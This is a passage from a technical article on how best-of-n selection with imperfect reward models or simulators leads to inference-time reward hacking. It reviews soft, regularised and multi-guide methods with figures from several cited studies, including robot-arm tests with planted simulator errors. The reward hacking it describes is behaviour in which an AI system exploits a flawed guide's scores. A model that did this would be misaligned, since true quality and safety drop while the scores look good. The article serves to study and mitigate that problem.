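Limits on change also don't cover much of the harm from blind spots. If a guide's scores ignore wrong numbers, the steered model can produce them as often as it did before, which stays within every limit even if a better guide would have removed most of them. The odds bound would cover this case only if the company knew how large a penalty was missing from the guide's scores.

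These figures can all be wrong for new kinds of input. A company that measured p, B and the defect rate on letters to landlords knows little about their values on requests for medical advice.

### Fewer candidates or weaker guidance

A lower β or a smaller pool more tightly limits how much of the guide's bias the stronger model can inherit, but it also loses some of what the guide does well.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why a guide that is accurate on ordinary outputs can still choose badly from a large pool. Best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely as before, so if the guide's root-mean-square error on ordinary outputs is ε, its average error on selected outputs can be as high as √n × ε. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, that limit is 0.2 with 16 candidates and 0.8 with 256. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n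 does nearly this badly in some cases. But more candidates also make the pool likelier to contain a good answer, so an intermediate n works best, and a developer may have no way to know which.

Some loss is provably unavoidable. No selection method, however much computing power it uses, can guarantee a loss below a certain level. That level rises with the guide's error and with how rarely the generator produces the best answers.

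Soft best-of-n picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). All candidates are equally likely when λ is zero, and the method approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) tested it using reward models with 44 million parameters to choose among replies from a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Another reward model served as the standard of true quality. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, a pattern known as reward hacking. Soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the peak without the later fall.

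λ is best when, among the outputs the system selects at that setting, those the guide ranks higher are no longer better on average. Finding this value requires a sample of outputs whose true quality is known. When a guide consistently gave worse outputs higher scores, the best λ was zero, which means not using the guide.

Khalaf and colleagues state that, as the number of candidates n grows, average true quality has at most one peak or one trough. That is true if quality changes direction only once along the guide's ranking, but not in general. Suppose the only good outputs are those between the 50th and 60th percentiles of the guide's scores and between the 99th and 99.5th. The chance of selecting a good output is 10.5% with one candidate, 12% with two, 5% with eight and 25% with 140, then falls towards zero. A developer who stopped adding candidates at the first decline would miss the higher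 peak.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem with a simulated robot arm. The model π0.5 proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, and a physics simulator with planted errors scored their safety and progress. The guide was this deliberately flawed simulator, not a weaker model. Across 60 tasks, increasing the number of proposed movements from one to 75 lowered the share of attempts that broke a safety rule from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, the share fell to 4.5%, so the planted errors account for 4.6 percentage points.

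In a further test with one type of planted error, Khattar and colleagues allowed only movements that the simulator predicted to be safe. The number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. No rule based only on the guide's predictions can remove such choices, because the guide predicts that they are safe. Soft selection helped a little, reducing violations from 7.8% to 5.2%, 9.5% to 7.2% and 9.8% to 8.2% for the three types of planted error. These figures probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because they come from the better settings among four that the researchers tried on the same tasks.

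### Regularised best-of-n

Another approach is to give less credit to unusual outputs, on which a guide is more likely to be wrong. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) proposed choosing the candidate with the highest value of

score + γ × average similarity to the candidates

A second model turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system measures similarity by comparing these lists. The method is ordinary best-of-n when γ is zero, and it picks the most typical reply regardless of the guide's scores when γ is very large. When γ is 1, a reply with a score of 2.8 and an average similarity of 0.7 beats one with a score of 3.0 and an average similarity of 0.4.

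Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) compared this method with ordinary best-of-n in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*. A 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral, wrote 128 replies to each prompt. Four of the five guides had roughly 0.4 to 3 billion parameters, and the fifth, RM-Mistral-7B, was about the same size as Mistral. Another 7-billion-parameter reward model, Eurus, judged the selected replies. The table shows how often each method beat ordinary best-of-n on prompts that tested harmlessness, with ties counted as half a win.

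| Guide | Correlation with Eurus | Random choice | Most typical reply | Regularised best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7% | 57.4% | 62.2% |
| SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3% | 50.7% | 57.1% |
| PairRM | 0.36 | 28.0% | 42.7% | 50.0% |
| OASST | 0.37 | 26.7% | 40.8% | 52.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 7.1% | 14.8% | 49.9% |

The gain was largest with SHP-Large, whose scores were almost unrelated to the judge's. A random choice also beat best-of-n with this guide, so much of the benefit came from relying less on a poor guide. With the best guide, regularisation made no difference. On two other sets of prompts, regularisation's win rates were between 49.0% and 52.5%.

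A simpler version subtracts γ divided by the reply's length, which penalises short replies. It won 49.9% to 54.8% of comparisons across all the tests. But Eurus, the judge, may give long replies higher scores, and the researchers also used its scores to choose γ. If Eurus does favour long replies, this version adds a length bias that Eurus scores as an improvement.

Penalising unusual replies with KL divergence worked badly, giving win rates from 13.9% to 50.0%. Jinnai and colleagues point out that this measure treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as completely different replies. Ichihara and colleagues add that language models give higher probabilities to short replies, so the penalty can favour short replies over better ones.

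Choosing γ for regularisation requires some examples of known quality, although about ten were enough in tests by Jinnai and colleagues. A more serious problem is that regularisation favours typical replies, so if most candidates repeat the same mistake, it will count against a correct reply for being unusual.

Huang and colleagues propose a different kind of regularisation, which multiplies each output's probability by a factor that rises linearly with the score, rather than exponentially, and is zero for low scores. The strength of the regularisation sets the largest possible factor, however many candidates the system draws. If that factor is ten, a feature found in 1% of the original outputs can't appear in more than 10% of the new ones, whereas best-of-n's ceiling rises towards 100% as the system draws more candidates. On school arithmetic with OASST as the guide, best-of-n's accuracy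 rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, while this method's accuracy didn't fall.

More recent methods also avoid the fall in performance. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that ordinary best-of-n can achieve the best possible win rate if n is well chosen, and gives a simpler regularised version whose performance doesn't decline as n increases. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports steady improvement on school arithmetic where ordinary best-of-n got worse. It also warns that a method can be too conservative and reject better replies that are only slightly unusual.

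### Combining guides and correcting them

Adding a second guide can reduce the bias without reducing the selection pressure. Suppose βB is 2, so the bias can multiply a feature's odds by up to 7.4. If the second guide judges quality equally well but lacks the bias, averaging the two guides' scores halves B and lowers the limit to 2.7. If both guides have the same bias, averaging doesn't help. In translation, people preferred the outputs chosen by a varied group of metrics to those chosen by a single metric. Jinnai and colleagues cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

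A system can require two verifiers to accept an answer. Suppose each accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the generator is right 2% of the time. With one verifier, 16% of accepted answers are right. Requiring both raises this to 62% if their errors are independent. But if both accept the same wrong answers and only their rejections of right ones are independent, it falls to 14%, because the second verifier rejects some right answers and no additional wrong ones.

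Correcting the guide lowers B directly and keeps the rest of its guidance. In one case, editing a reward model's last step removed most of the extra length it had added to replies. If β is 3, lowering B from 1 to 0.1 reduces the limit on the change in odds from a factor of 20 to 1.35. But someone has to identify the bias first, and a correction can go too far. With the same β, a correction that turns a bonus of 1 for lists into a penalty of 0.2 reduces the odds of a list to 55% of what they would be under an unbiased guide.

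A correction that works on one kind of task may not work on others. Khattar and colleagues changed the weights that their flawed simulator gave to safety and progress. With the new weights, the robot safely finished 43 of 50 attempts on one group of tasks involving human safety, up from 34 with soft selection and the original weights. Across 57 tasks that they hadn't used to set the weights, safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%. With another type of planted error, the new weights made both safety and completion worse.

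### Spending correct labels where guides disagree

Correct labels are expensive, so it makes sense to use them where they are most likely to reveal a mistake. In the example of two verifiers with correlated errors, checking the 90 answers on which they disagreed revealed 45 of the first verifier's mistakes, while checking 90 answers at random would have revealed about nine. Checking only disagreements would miss the mistakes that both verifiers made, so some labels should still go to a random sample of the answers on which they agree.

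Correct labels also help in training, although some methods, such as retraining a student on its most confident examples, don't need any. Li and Cai show that, for linear students, combining weak supervisors with correct labels can beat any method that uses the correct labels alone. This happens when there are too few correct labels to learn the task from and the best mixture of supervisors already captures most of the task.
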